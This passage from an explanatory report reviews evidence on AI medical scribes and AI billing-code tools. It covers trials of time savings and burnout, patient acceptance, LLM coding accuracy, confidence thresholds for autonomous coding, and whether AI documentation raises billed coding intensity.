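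Some regulators also rely on the clinician's review. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician checks the summary. Australia's regulator exempts software that only transcribes the conversation, but not software that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. Nine of the products in Ontario's test did something similar by mistake, adding tests, referrals or findings that were not in the recordings.

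## What trials show about time, burnout and the number of visits

A scribe saves time only if correcting its draft is quicker than writing a note. Most early studies timed volunteers before and after they got a scribe, so they could not separate the scribe's effect from the effects of other changes. In late 2025 the journal NEJM AI published the first two trials in which researchers randomly chose who got a scribe, or when.

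### Two products against usual care

The larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from November 2024 to early January 2025. Researchers led by Paul Lukac randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to DAX, to Nabla or to their usual way of writing notes. They balanced the groups on time spent in notes, burnout score and clinic days per week. The table shows the difference between each scribe group and the usual-care group. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a range that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

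| Measure | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

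Nabla saved time and DAX did not clearly do so, but their intervals overlap too much for the trial to show that Nabla is faster.

The saving was small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The usual-care group, which had no scribe, also cut its time by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounts for about 23 seconds of the reduction. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

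These are averages over all visits, but physicians given Nabla used it in only 29.5 per cent of their visits, and those given DAX in 33.5 per cent. If the whole saving came from the visits with a scribe, it would be about 78 seconds per visit. A doctor who used the scribe all day might save less per visit, because physicians presumably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

Physicians with DAX saved no measurable time, yet their survey scores for burnout, task load and exhaustion improved at least as much as those of the Nabla group. A scribe may make the work less tiring even if it takes as long, since a doctor who isn't typing can concentrate on the patient. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and those who had just received a new tool may have answered more positively than colleagues who had to wait for one. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations,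 and its researchers want larger trials to confirm the survey findings.

### Three waves in Wisconsin

Majid Afshar and colleagues ran the second trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, with Abridge as the scribe. All 66 clinicians eventually got the scribe, at randomly assigned times. Everyone worked as usual for six weeks, then a third of the group switched to the scribe every six weeks, so that all of them had it for the last six of the 24 weeks. The researchers could therefore compare each clinician's results before and after the switch, and use the clinicians still waiting to estimate what would have changed anyway. The group consisted of 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The health system and the US National Institutes of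 Health paid for the trial, and Abridge contributed no money.

*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports the trial's two main outcomes, both from a survey that clinicians answered on a five-point scale. Work exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62), and professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28, p = 0.04). The rise in fulfilment was not statistically significant under the trial's rules. The researchers had split the usual 5 per cent allowance for false positives between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 per cent.

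Clinicians also spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes (0.17 to 0.55), or about 22 minutes. This result held when the researchers removed the most extreme 0.5 per cent of observations. After-hours work fell by 0.50 hours a day (0.09 to 0.90), but the saving shrank to 0.19 hours (0.00 to 0.38) and was no longer statistically significant without the top 3 per cent. Afshar and Baumann attribute the outliers to the step that converts raw EHR usage to an eight-hour day.

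Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians used Abridge for 38 per cent of the trial's 71,487 notes. This figure is not comparable with the similar UCLA rate because it includes the weeks before clinicians had the scribe, which made up about half of the trial. Once they had it, median use was 71 per cent. Higher use probably explains part of the larger time saving in Wisconsin, although the trials also differed in product and in how they measured time. Singh's *First RCTs of AI Scribing Tech on Clinician Outcomes* puts the savings across the two trials and three products at 7 to 22 minutes a day.

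Twelve of the 66 clinicians had worked with a scribe before the trial, so for them the software replaced human help instead of their own typing. Human scribes are a demanding comparison for software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments in which they cut documentation time by 36 per cent. After the trial, UW Health extended Abridge to 556 clinicians and reduced the number using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. A hospital can therefore save money on scribes even if its clinicians save little time.

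A later trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 160 outpatient clinicians to use two unnamed products in opposite orders. Product B saved 3.2 more minutes a day on notes than product A (1.5 to 4.9), and clinicians rated it 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Burnout scores fell from their starting level with both. No group worked without a scribe, so the trial is much more useful for choosing between products than for deciding whether to use one.

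### Five academic health systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions between June 2023 and August 2025. During the study, 1,809 of them got access to one of three products: DAX, Abridge or Ambience. The researchers compared the change in these clinicians' time with the change over the same months among colleagues without access (a difference-in-differences analysis). They expressed all times per eight hours of scheduled patient appointments.

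| Clinicians with access to a scribe | Minutes saved on notes | Minutes saved after hours | Extra visits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.3) | 3.1 (−0.5 to 6.8) | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 27.3 (23.1 to 31.6) | 5.5 (−0.9 to 12.0) | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |
| Primary care | 26.9 (22.1 to 31.7) | 3.4 (−3.4 to 10.2) | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 (9.9 to 15.1) | 2.6 (−1.8 to 6.9) | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
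| Surgical specialties | 7.0 (1.2 to 12.8) | 5.1 (−5.6 to 15.9) | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |

The overall saving of 16 minutes is about a tenth of the time these clinicians spent on notes. Total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4 minutes, so some of the time saved went to other work there, perhaps messages from patients or test results. Time in the EHR outside working hours did not change significantly, though some alternative analyses found a reduction, and the analysis of women alone found one of 6.2 minutes.

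Only 32 per cent of the clinicians with access used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Use data were missing for a quarter of them, so the true share may be higher; among those with known use, it was 43 per cent. Heavy users saved nearly three times as much time on notes as the rest, but nobody assigned them to heavy use. Clinicians who benefit more from a scribe will use it more, so making reluctant colleagues use it more often might not save them as much time.

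Part of the measured saving comes from the comparison group slowing down. In the unadjusted averages, clinicians with a scribe spent about 7 minutes less on notes than before, while those without one spent about 7 minutes more. The method assumes that the clinicians with a scribe would also have slowed down without it. The two groups had followed roughly parallel trends beforehand, which supports this assumption, but the volunteers might have avoided the slowdown even without a scribe.

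### Kaiser Permanente's first year

An account of Kaiser Permanente's Northern California roll-out, led by Aaron Tierney, estimates that an AI scribe saved its 7,260 users nearly 16,000 hours of documentation. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that the top third of users accounted for 89 per cent of all activations and saved two and a half times as much time per note as lighter users. Time per appointment and note-taking outside 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. also fell.

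The account comes from the organisation that bought and promoted the scribe, and physicians chose whether to use it. Before the roll-out, users spent more time on notes per appointment than their colleagues and had fewer visits a day. Such physicians have more to gain from a scribe, but some would probably have got faster without one, since an unusually slow spell rarely lasts.

### Two minutes a visit or two hours a year

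Sixteen thousand hours comes to only about 2.2 hours for each of the 7,260 physicians, over more than a year. The two minutes per appointment that GAO cites would add up to far more. GAO does not name its source, but it equates the two minutes with 20 per cent of documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a single-site study with a matching result, a 20.4 per cent reduction in time in notes per appointment. That study is probably the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, which compared clinicians' time before and after they started using a scribe.

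The two figures measure different things, and arithmetic accounts for most of the gap between them. Suppose a busy doctor sees 4,000 patients a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Hours saved per clinician |
|---|---|
| Two minutes at every one of 4,000 visits | 133 |
| Two minutes at the 355 visits for which the average Kaiser physician used the scribe | 12 |
| Kaiser's estimated total, divided by all 7,260 physicians | 2.2 |

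The first drop, from 133 hours to 12, occurs because most physicians rarely used the scribe. GAO's figure is per appointment, while the Kaiser average includes thousands of light users. If savings were proportional to use, the top third of Kaiser's users would have saved about six hours each and everyone else about 20 minutes.

The second drop comes from a smaller saving per visit. Kaiser's total works out at 22 seconds for each visit with a scribe, about a fifth of GAO's two minutes. One reason is that the same percentage cut saves less time on shorter notes. If GAO's two minutes is a 20 per cent cut, the clinicians in its study were spending about ten minutes on each note. Physicians at UCLA spent four and a half, so a 20 per cent cut there would save only 54 seconds. Another reason is that before-and-after studies don't subtract the improvement among physicians without a scribe. Doing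 so nearly halved the UCLA result. Kaiser's light users and non-users also seem to have got somewhat faster.

The five-system study falls in between. Its saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments adds up to about 37 hours a year for a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week and 46 working weeks, and the heavy users' 27 minutes adds up to about 63. The Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded in March 2025, before any of the trials had appeared, that the evidence for time savings was limited, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribes Help With Burnout, But Financial Impact Unclear* (2025). Later evidence supports a modest saving. A hospital planning its budget should multiply any saving per visit by the share of visits in which its clinicians will use the scribe.

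### Few extra visits

Saving sixteen minutes in every eight hours of appointments would make room for roughly one more short visit. In the five-system study, having a scribe was associated with about one extra visit every two weeks relative to clinicians without one, an increase of 1.7 per cent. Average weekly visits fell in both groups after the roll-outs began, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. Primary care clinicians saved the most time of the three specialty groups but had no significant increase in visits.

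None of the five institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Clinics set schedules weeks ahead, so clinicians may use the few minutes they save at a time to finish a note before the next patient or to make the visit less rushed. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $167 per clinician a month. In a study of 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), those with a scribe generated 5.8 per cent more relative value units, but units can rise through higher-paying codes as well as more visits.

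### Surveys of burnout

Studies without a control group report the largest falls in burnout. In the six-system study *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of the 263 clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. RheumNow's *Ambient Dictation Works and Reduces Burnout* (2025) describes a fall of 21.2 percentage points in a survey at two academic centres. Response rates were low, and clinicians who disliked the scribe or had stopped using it may not have answered. In the pilot *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported a lighter workload, but their burnout did not change significantly.

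*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that includes 13 studies of AI scribes, rates the evidence as limited. Its pooled results favour scribes on burnout, but the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no effect. The pooled estimate for documentation time is also uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. Most of the studies tested Abridge or DAX.

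The two randomised trials are better evidence, since a control group or a later wave answered the same survey at the same time. Their results still depend on clinicians who knew whether they had a scribe, and all the Wisconsin participants had to be willing to use one. In interviews with ten of them after the trial, seven were very positive and three had mixed but improving views. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took the scribe away. That response is hard to attribute to politeness, and it suggests that clinicians value something that measurements of time don't capture.

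### What the clocks miss

Most of the time figures come from EHR logs, which record activity on the screen. They leave out time a doctor spends explaining the scribe to a patient, reading a draft in a separate phone app or trying to remember what the patient said. They may also include time when a note is open but the doctor is doing something else. Clinicians' own estimates are no more reliable. In the ambulatory pilot, logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside the clinic. The log analysis covered only the heavier users, so the true gap between logged and reported savings is probably wider.

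Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, avoided both problems by having trained observers time nine clinicians in Singapore through 169 consultations. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it, a saving of 15 per cent. The length of the consultation and the total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians made eye contact for 77.1 per cent of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6 per cent without it. The clinicians were experienced users of a scribe that their hospital had built, and the sessions were not randomised, but the saving is close to the log-based results.

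Results from simulations are much more favourable. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3 per cent of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one, and total documentation time fell by 69.1 per cent. The clinicians in the simulation had no other patients waiting, no inbox and no real chart to reconcile with the note.

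No study followed clinicians for long. The UCLA trial lasted two months, the first Wisconsin wave had the scribe for 18 weeks, and the five-system estimates are most reliable for the first five months. Clinicians may get quicker with practice, or they may check less carefully as the novelty wears off, which would also show up as time saved. Afshar and Baumann also point out that a company can update its scribe without notice, so the product in week 15 of a trial may differ from the one in week 2.

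Longer notes could shift work to other people. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a study in which scribes modestly reduced the median time clinicians spent on documentation but lengthened their notes. The next doctor, nurse or coder has to read the extra text, and a study that times only the note's author does not measure the time they spend reading it.

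### Patients

Most patients accept the scribe when their doctor asks. At UCLA fewer than 10 per cent declined, and in Wisconsin only 22 patients did. Many say it improves the visit, or at least does no harm. In Kaiser's survey, which had 118 responses, 47 per cent thought their doctor looked at the screen less, 56 per cent noticed no effect on how much the doctor spoke to them directly, and 8 per cent felt some discomfort. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

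In interviews, patients in Wisconsin described clearer explanations and more readable notes, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part. None of these surveys compared patients' answers with those of patients whose doctors had no scribe.

UCLA researchers have planned a stronger test, described in UCLA Health's registry entry *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026). They will use routine questionnaires in which patients rate how well the doctor explained things, listened, showed respect and gave them enough time. Because the trial assigned physicians at random, any difference in scores should be due to the scribe. The analysis covers only visits in English, so it cannot show whether patients who speak other languages fared differently. The registry lists no results yet.

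There is even less evidence about effects on patients' health. Clinicians in the six-system study reported better access to urgent appointments, but the study did not check this against waiting times. UCLA researchers have called for longer studies across several institutions to measure the effects on the quality and cost of care.

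## How notes become billing codes

After the clinician signs the note, a coder translates it into codes for the claim. The coder can be working from a few lines about one visit or a hospital record of several thousand words. They usually pick a handful of codes from the more than 70,000 diagnosis codes in ICD-10-CM, the expanded US version of ICD-10, and from the separate CPT list of services.

Coders look up a term in the code book's index and then read the full entry for the code, which may call for more detail or a second code. Official guidelines also set rules on the order of codes and the evidence for them, and require the most specific code that the record supports. Coders include only conditions that affected the patient's care during the current visit or stay, so they usually leave out past illnesses.

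Injuries take the most steps to code. If the woman with back pain had strained her back by falling off a ladder in her garden, the coder would list the strain first (S39.012A), then the fall (W11.XXXA) and the garden (Y92.017). The final A in the first two codes means she is still receiving active treatment. A doctor might not write down where she fell, because it makes no difference to the treatment.

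### Coding the back pain note by hand

The assessment in the accurate draft of the back pain note is low back pain that is not improving with treatment. In October 2021 ICD-10-CM replaced its low back pain code, M54.5, with three narrower ones. M54.51 covers pain that starts in the endplates of the vertebrae, M54.59 covers other specified types, and M54.50 covers low back pain without further detail. The note gives no cause, so the coder picks M54.50. The doctor may have ordered the MRI because of a suspected slipped disc, but outpatient rules do not let coders bill a suspected diagnosis as confirmed.

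The coder then grades the doctor's decision-making to find the E/M level. The AMA's criteria, reproduced in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), have three elements.

| Element | What the note supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | One acute, uncomplicated illness | Low |
| Data | One test ordered (the next grade needs two items) | Minimal |
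| Risk | Over-the-counter ibuprofen | Low |

The visit gets the highest grade that at least two of the elements reach. Here that grade is low, so the code for an established patient is 99213 (level 3).

The scribe's faulty draft, which recorded the husband's numb foot as the patient's, could change both codes. A coder, unable to detect the mistake from the note, might add R20.0, for numbness, and grade the problem as moderate because it is undiagnosed and its outlook is uncertain. The visit would stay at level 3, since only one element would have risen. But if the doctor had also prescribed a stronger painkiller, risk would be moderate too, and the visit would move to level 4, which pays about $34 more at Medicare's 2020 rates.

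Skilled coders often disagree even when the note is accurate. Nassar and colleagues had an expert recode 117 real visits, and the expert chose a different code from the hospital's professional coder in 65 (56 per cent). They also cite a federal review that found 42 per cent of Medicare's E/M claims miscoded in 2010. The measured accuracy of coding software therefore depends heavily on whose codes the testers treat as correct.

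### Classifiers and direct questions

Some computer-assisted coding tools use fixed rules, and others use a classifier, a model that scores every code it knows and proposes those above a cut-off. Classifiers learn from past records, so they do best on codes that appear often in those records and do poorly on new ones. In a Taiwanese study, models trained on records from 2019 to 2021 could not produce the code for a history of COVID-19 because it was not in their training data.

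Developers hoped that an LLM would not need this training, because the text it had learned from covered nearly every disease. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) describes the best-known early test, in which researchers at the New York hospital group gave models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, but it matched only 33.9 per cent of the ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8 per cent of the CPT codes exactly. When asked for the code for a nodular prostate without urinary obstruction, it gave the code for a nodular prostate. Because an LLM writes a code piece by piece, it can easily produce a neighbouring code or one that does not exist.

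Training language models on medical coding greatly improves their accuracy. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on hospital records from MIMIC-III. With only instructions and examples, the best scored 5.7 out of 100 on F1, while a strong classifier called PLM-ICD scored 59.7. Training on notes paired with their codes, followed by further training that rewarded more accurate sets of codes, made the models competitive with the classifiers.

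The Taiwanese study *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 100,000 discharge summaries from one hospital. The model's F1 score was 0.78 on new records from that hospital but 0.64 at a second hospital, where doctors spread the relevant details across more sections of the summary and the mix of diagnoses was different.

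### Looking codes up

An LLM can also consult references, as a human coder does. In a later study at Mount Sinai, a model read an emergency physician's note and described the diagnosis in plain language. Software then found the 10 most similar descriptions in a database of over a million hospital records, and the model chose among them. *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports that on 500 visits the method was at least as accurate as human coders. AJMC (2025) reports that the hospital group was piloting it in its EHR, at first only for the primary diagnosis.

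Choosing a code from a short list is much easier than coding a whole record. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical phrases in Portuguese, each with candidate codes retrieved from a primary care classification. Twenty-eight of the models had F1 scores above 0.8.

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on full discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, using 150 summaries for ordinary coding and 153 for injuries and their causes. The table shows F1 scores for the PLM-ICD classifier and for three ways of using the same LLM, Claude Opus 4.6. Rare codes appeared at most 100 times in the classifier's training data, and common codes appeared more than 1,000 times.

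| Method | Rare codes | Common codes | Rare injury codes | Common injury codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.227 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| LLM from memory | 0.182 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| LLM with fixed lookup steps | 0.560 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| LLM with free use of lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

The fixed sequence worked well for most diagnoses, especially rare ones, but could not go back to look for the extra codes that an injury needs. With free use of the tools, the LLM could search the index, read entries and consult the guidelines in any order, but it still missed many injury codes. In 66 to 86 per cent of the misses, depending on the type of code, no search had returned the right code. The LLM often left out the code for where an accident happened because nothing in the note prompts a search for it, although the rules require it.

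Yock and colleagues' software also rejected any code that the LLM had not found in the book. This stops invented codes but not wrong ones. Only 56 per cent of the codes Claude submitted matched the hospital's. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because hospital coders sometimes enter conditions that the discharge summary does not mention. Even so, scores like these are too low for billing without review.

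Models do better on narrower tasks, but their scores still depend on which cases the testers choose. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models*, a model trained to bill from radiology reports scored 88.6 per cent on its full validation set and 70.3 per cent on a harder sample of real cases. In *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, a German study of brain tumour surgery, professional coders were nearly perfect and clearly beat the GPT models, while the surgeons' own coding was no better than GPT-4o's. The models' most common mistake was to bill for a skull repair when the surgeon had only put the removed piece of bone back.

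For E/M levels, Nassar and colleagues, who work at the EHR company Oracle, had GPT-4o grade each element and then check its grades against a checklist. Ordinary rules combined the grades into a code. On 99 visits, the system chose the exact code about 37 percentage points more often than a commercial rule-based product, but only 5 points more often than a single detailed prompt that included the patient's other EHR data. They published only the differences, so the system's error rate is unknown. Some of the worked examples it used came from other visits in the test set, which may have raised its accuracy.

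### Coding without a person

Autonomous coding software sends codes directly to the claim when its confidence exceeds a set threshold and passes the other charts to a human coder. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but less automation. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) shows this trade-off on MIMIC-IV hospital encounters, though its test sorted the encounters rather than assigning billing codes.

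| Confidence threshold | Share handled automatically | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 99% |

A weak model can reach 99 per cent accuracy this way only by leaving nearly all the coding to people. The same approach automates much more on easier tasks. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* describes an older method that automatically coded 79 per cent of short Chinese diagnoses, with an F-score of 97 per cent.

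Emergency visits in the United States fall between these two cases. Morey, Winters and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Predict Billing Code Levels of Emergency Department Encounters*, trained a model on notes, orders and other data from 321,893 adult visits to the Mayo Clinic's health system over nine months. About half were level 5, the highest ordinary level. At its normal setting, the model correctly judged whether a visit was level 5 in 92 per cent of cases, making about 80 mistakes per 1,000 visits. With a 95 per cent threshold, 99 per cent of the visits it marked as level 5 were correct, but it found only 57 per cent of all level 5 visits. In 1,000 visits, it would mark about 294 as level 5, three of them wrongly, and leave the other 706 for a coder or a further model. Nearly all of those mistakes would probably be overbilling, because only critical care ranks above level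 5.

A threshold is only useful if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Checking codes against the book did not provide that signal in Yock and colleagues' test, as the LLM had looked up most of the wrong codes and submitted them anyway. Correct codes tended to appear earlier in its searches, which software could use as a clue. Hospitals should also set the threshold using their own notes, since the Taiwanese model's accuracy fell so far at a second hospital.

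Companies advertise much higher accuracy than independent researchers have found on full records. GAO reports one developer's statement that its software was more than 95 per cent accurate at a health system with five hospitals, and cut coding costs in the system's emergency departments by over $1 million a year. CombineHealth (2025), another seller, advertises 98.4 per cent for emergency visits. Even if true, such figures may cover only the charts that the software was confident enough to code, or count each code separately. If a chart has five codes and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 77 per cent of the time. GAO warns that few independent studies exist. A buyer needs to know what share of charts the software coded alone, and who checked them.

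Some companies argue that their products are safe because people review cases below a threshold. One seller's article, *How AI Medical Coding Is Transforming Emergency Departments*, contrasts this design with the automation behind a $23 million settlement by UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group. According to the Justice Department's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, from 2017 to 2021 the group automatically billed level 5 whenever staff had checked a patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department, except in stays of under an hour. The settlement resolved allegations, and no court found UCHealth liable.

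Human reviewers do not help if managers ignore them. Colorado Public Radio's *UCHealth says it will pay $23 million* (2024) reports that UCHealth's own coding employees had complained about the rule many times. A confidence threshold would not have caught the problem either, because a fixed rule does not flag uncertain cases for review.

### Before and after the claim

Hospitals also use AI to find missing detail before they bill. For a patient with pneumonia, the software might flag blood tests that suggest kidney failure not recorded in the notes, and draft a question asking the doctor what the results mean. A fair question leaves the answer open, because a diagnosis of kidney failure could move the stay into a higher-paying group. CombineHealth advertises that its product finds five times as many documentation gaps, but a gap should be filled only if the patient had the condition. Each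 question also takes up a doctor's time.

Pre-bill review comes next. Abridge's version also draws on the recorded conversations, so it could catch a diagnosis that the doctor discussed but never wrote down. Pennic names Reid Health, a hospital group in Indiana and Ohio, among the early users. The tool is probably too new to have independent results.

Denial prediction uses an insurer's past decisions to estimate whether it will refuse a claim. A fixed rule can flag a missing date of birth, whereas a prediction model could learn that one insurer tends to refuse MRI claims for back pain when the record contains no physiotherapy notes. Staff could then attach the notes before sending the claim. Predictions become less reliable when the insurer changes its policy, and a predicted denial does not mean that the code is wrong. CombineHealth advertises up to 75 per cent fewer coding-related denials,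 but a comparison with similar hospitals that did not use its product would be stronger evidence.

If the insurer refuses to pay, an LLM can draft the appeal from the reason for the denial, the insurer's policy and relevant passages of the record. Language models are well suited to this task, but the letter can repeat an error in the note or add a treatment the patient never had, so staff have to check every fact in it. Cheaper letters would let hospitals contest claims that they now write off, though these appeals would probably succeed less often than the stronger cases they already pursue. Appeals of refused prior authorisations raise further questions because the patient may still be waiting for care.

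There is little published research on any of these uses. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* found few papers on AI for billing or prior approval in radiology, despite comprehensive searches. Claims analyses covered in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* suggest that billed levels rose after hospitals adopted AI scribes.

### Coders' time and jobs

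Two trials have measured whether suggested codes make coding faster. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (2025), Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues had 15 health workers code 300 notes with and without a tool that suggested five to seven codes. For longer notes, averaging about 300 words, the tool cut the median time by 46 per cent, or about two minutes. For notes about half as long, it made no significant difference to the time. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent on long notes and from 60 to 70 per cent on short ones, but with so few participants, chance could explain both gains.

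Dai and colleagues tested three AI coding tools during a hospital's normal work. Over 13 weeks, 10 coders rotated weekly between the tools and coding by hand, and they coded 10,688 discharge summaries. All three tools saved time. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most, although its F1 was 0.53 and the best model's was up to 0.78, so time savings are poor evidence that a tool's suggestions are good. Changes in workload from week to week could have been mistaken for effects of the tools, and a national update to the codes ended the trial early.

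GAO expects the newer tools either to make coders faster or to replace them. If a hospital cuts its coding costs by $1 million, the savings may come from employing fewer coders, cutting overtime or using fewer contractors. The remaining jobs are likely to be harder, because the software handles the simple charts first, and someone still has to audit a sample of its coding. The share of labour saved would then be smaller than the share of charts automated.

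The Taiwanese coders with less than 10 years' experience were less satisfied with the tools than their senior colleagues were, perhaps because they found it harder to judge a suggestion. Another coder, close to retirement, refused to use the tools and left the trial. If simple charts no longer reach coders, new coders will also lose the work that would have taught them to judge difficult ones.

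## Whether AI documentation raises what is billed

Hospitals and doctors have been billing for more complex care since AI scribes and coding tools arrived. Coding intensity, the average severity or complexity of the codes billed, can rise because patients are sicker, clinicians record more of what they do, or someone bills for more than the care supports. AI tools could raise it without a change in care, because a fuller note or an added diagnosis can support a higher E/M level or DRG.

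### One visit at two prices

Suppose the woman with back pain also has high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid, both under control. During the visit the doctor asks about them and renews both prescriptions, which takes about a minute. Afterwards the doctor hurriedly types a note that mentions only the back pain. That note supports level 3, for which Medicare pays about $95 in 2026.

A scribe would have put both conditions and both prescriptions in the note. Under the AMA's criteria, two stable chronic illnesses raise the grade for problems to moderate, and managing a prescription does the same for risk. The visit then reaches level 4, for which Medicare pays about $136, although the patient's care is the same with or without the scribe.

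The extra $40 or so corrects undercoding, since the doctor did the work and the hurried note would have led the practice to bill too little. It would be upcoding if the patient had only mentioned the two conditions in passing, the draft had listed them as "stable, continue treatment", and the practice had billed level 4. Revenue can also rise because the doctor finishes notes sooner and sees another patient. The insurer then pays more, but for more care.

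An AI scribe could lower the bill of a doctor who bills by time, because time spent writing the note on the day of the visit counts towards the total, and a scribe reduces it. But Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, expect scribes mainly to raise bills. They consider undercoding common, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex a decision was. They also note that companies have begun to market scribes as a way to increase revenue as well as reduce paperwork.

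### Office visits

Trilliant Health, a health data company, used national claims data to follow six large health systems from 2018 to 2024. It chose them because they had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The table, from the company's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, gives the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
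|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant estimates the rise at about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. It did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes. Large roll-outs began only in late 2023, so few of the doctors could have been using a scribe for most of the period. Levels were also rising nationally. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the share of established-patient visits in doctors' offices billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023. That 6.5-point increase covers a single code over five years, but it is nearly as large as the increases for established patients at systems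 A and C.

The January 2021 billing rules, which stopped counting history and examination, took effect midway through the period and probably made level 4 easier to reach. Trilliant therefore also compared 2021 with 2024. High-level visits by established patients still became more common in every diagnosis group, by 2 points for ear diseases and by 16 for a category for reasons other than illness, such as check-ups. Some of the increase could come from doctors gradually learning the new rules.

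Trilliant concludes that the scribes are probably documenting more completely, and that widespread fraud would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or software companies. But a scribe that tends to write generous notes could raise billing levels at every hospital that buys it without any conspiracy. Trilliant also treats coding as largely a matter of applying rules mechanically, but experienced coders often disagree about the level of the same visit.

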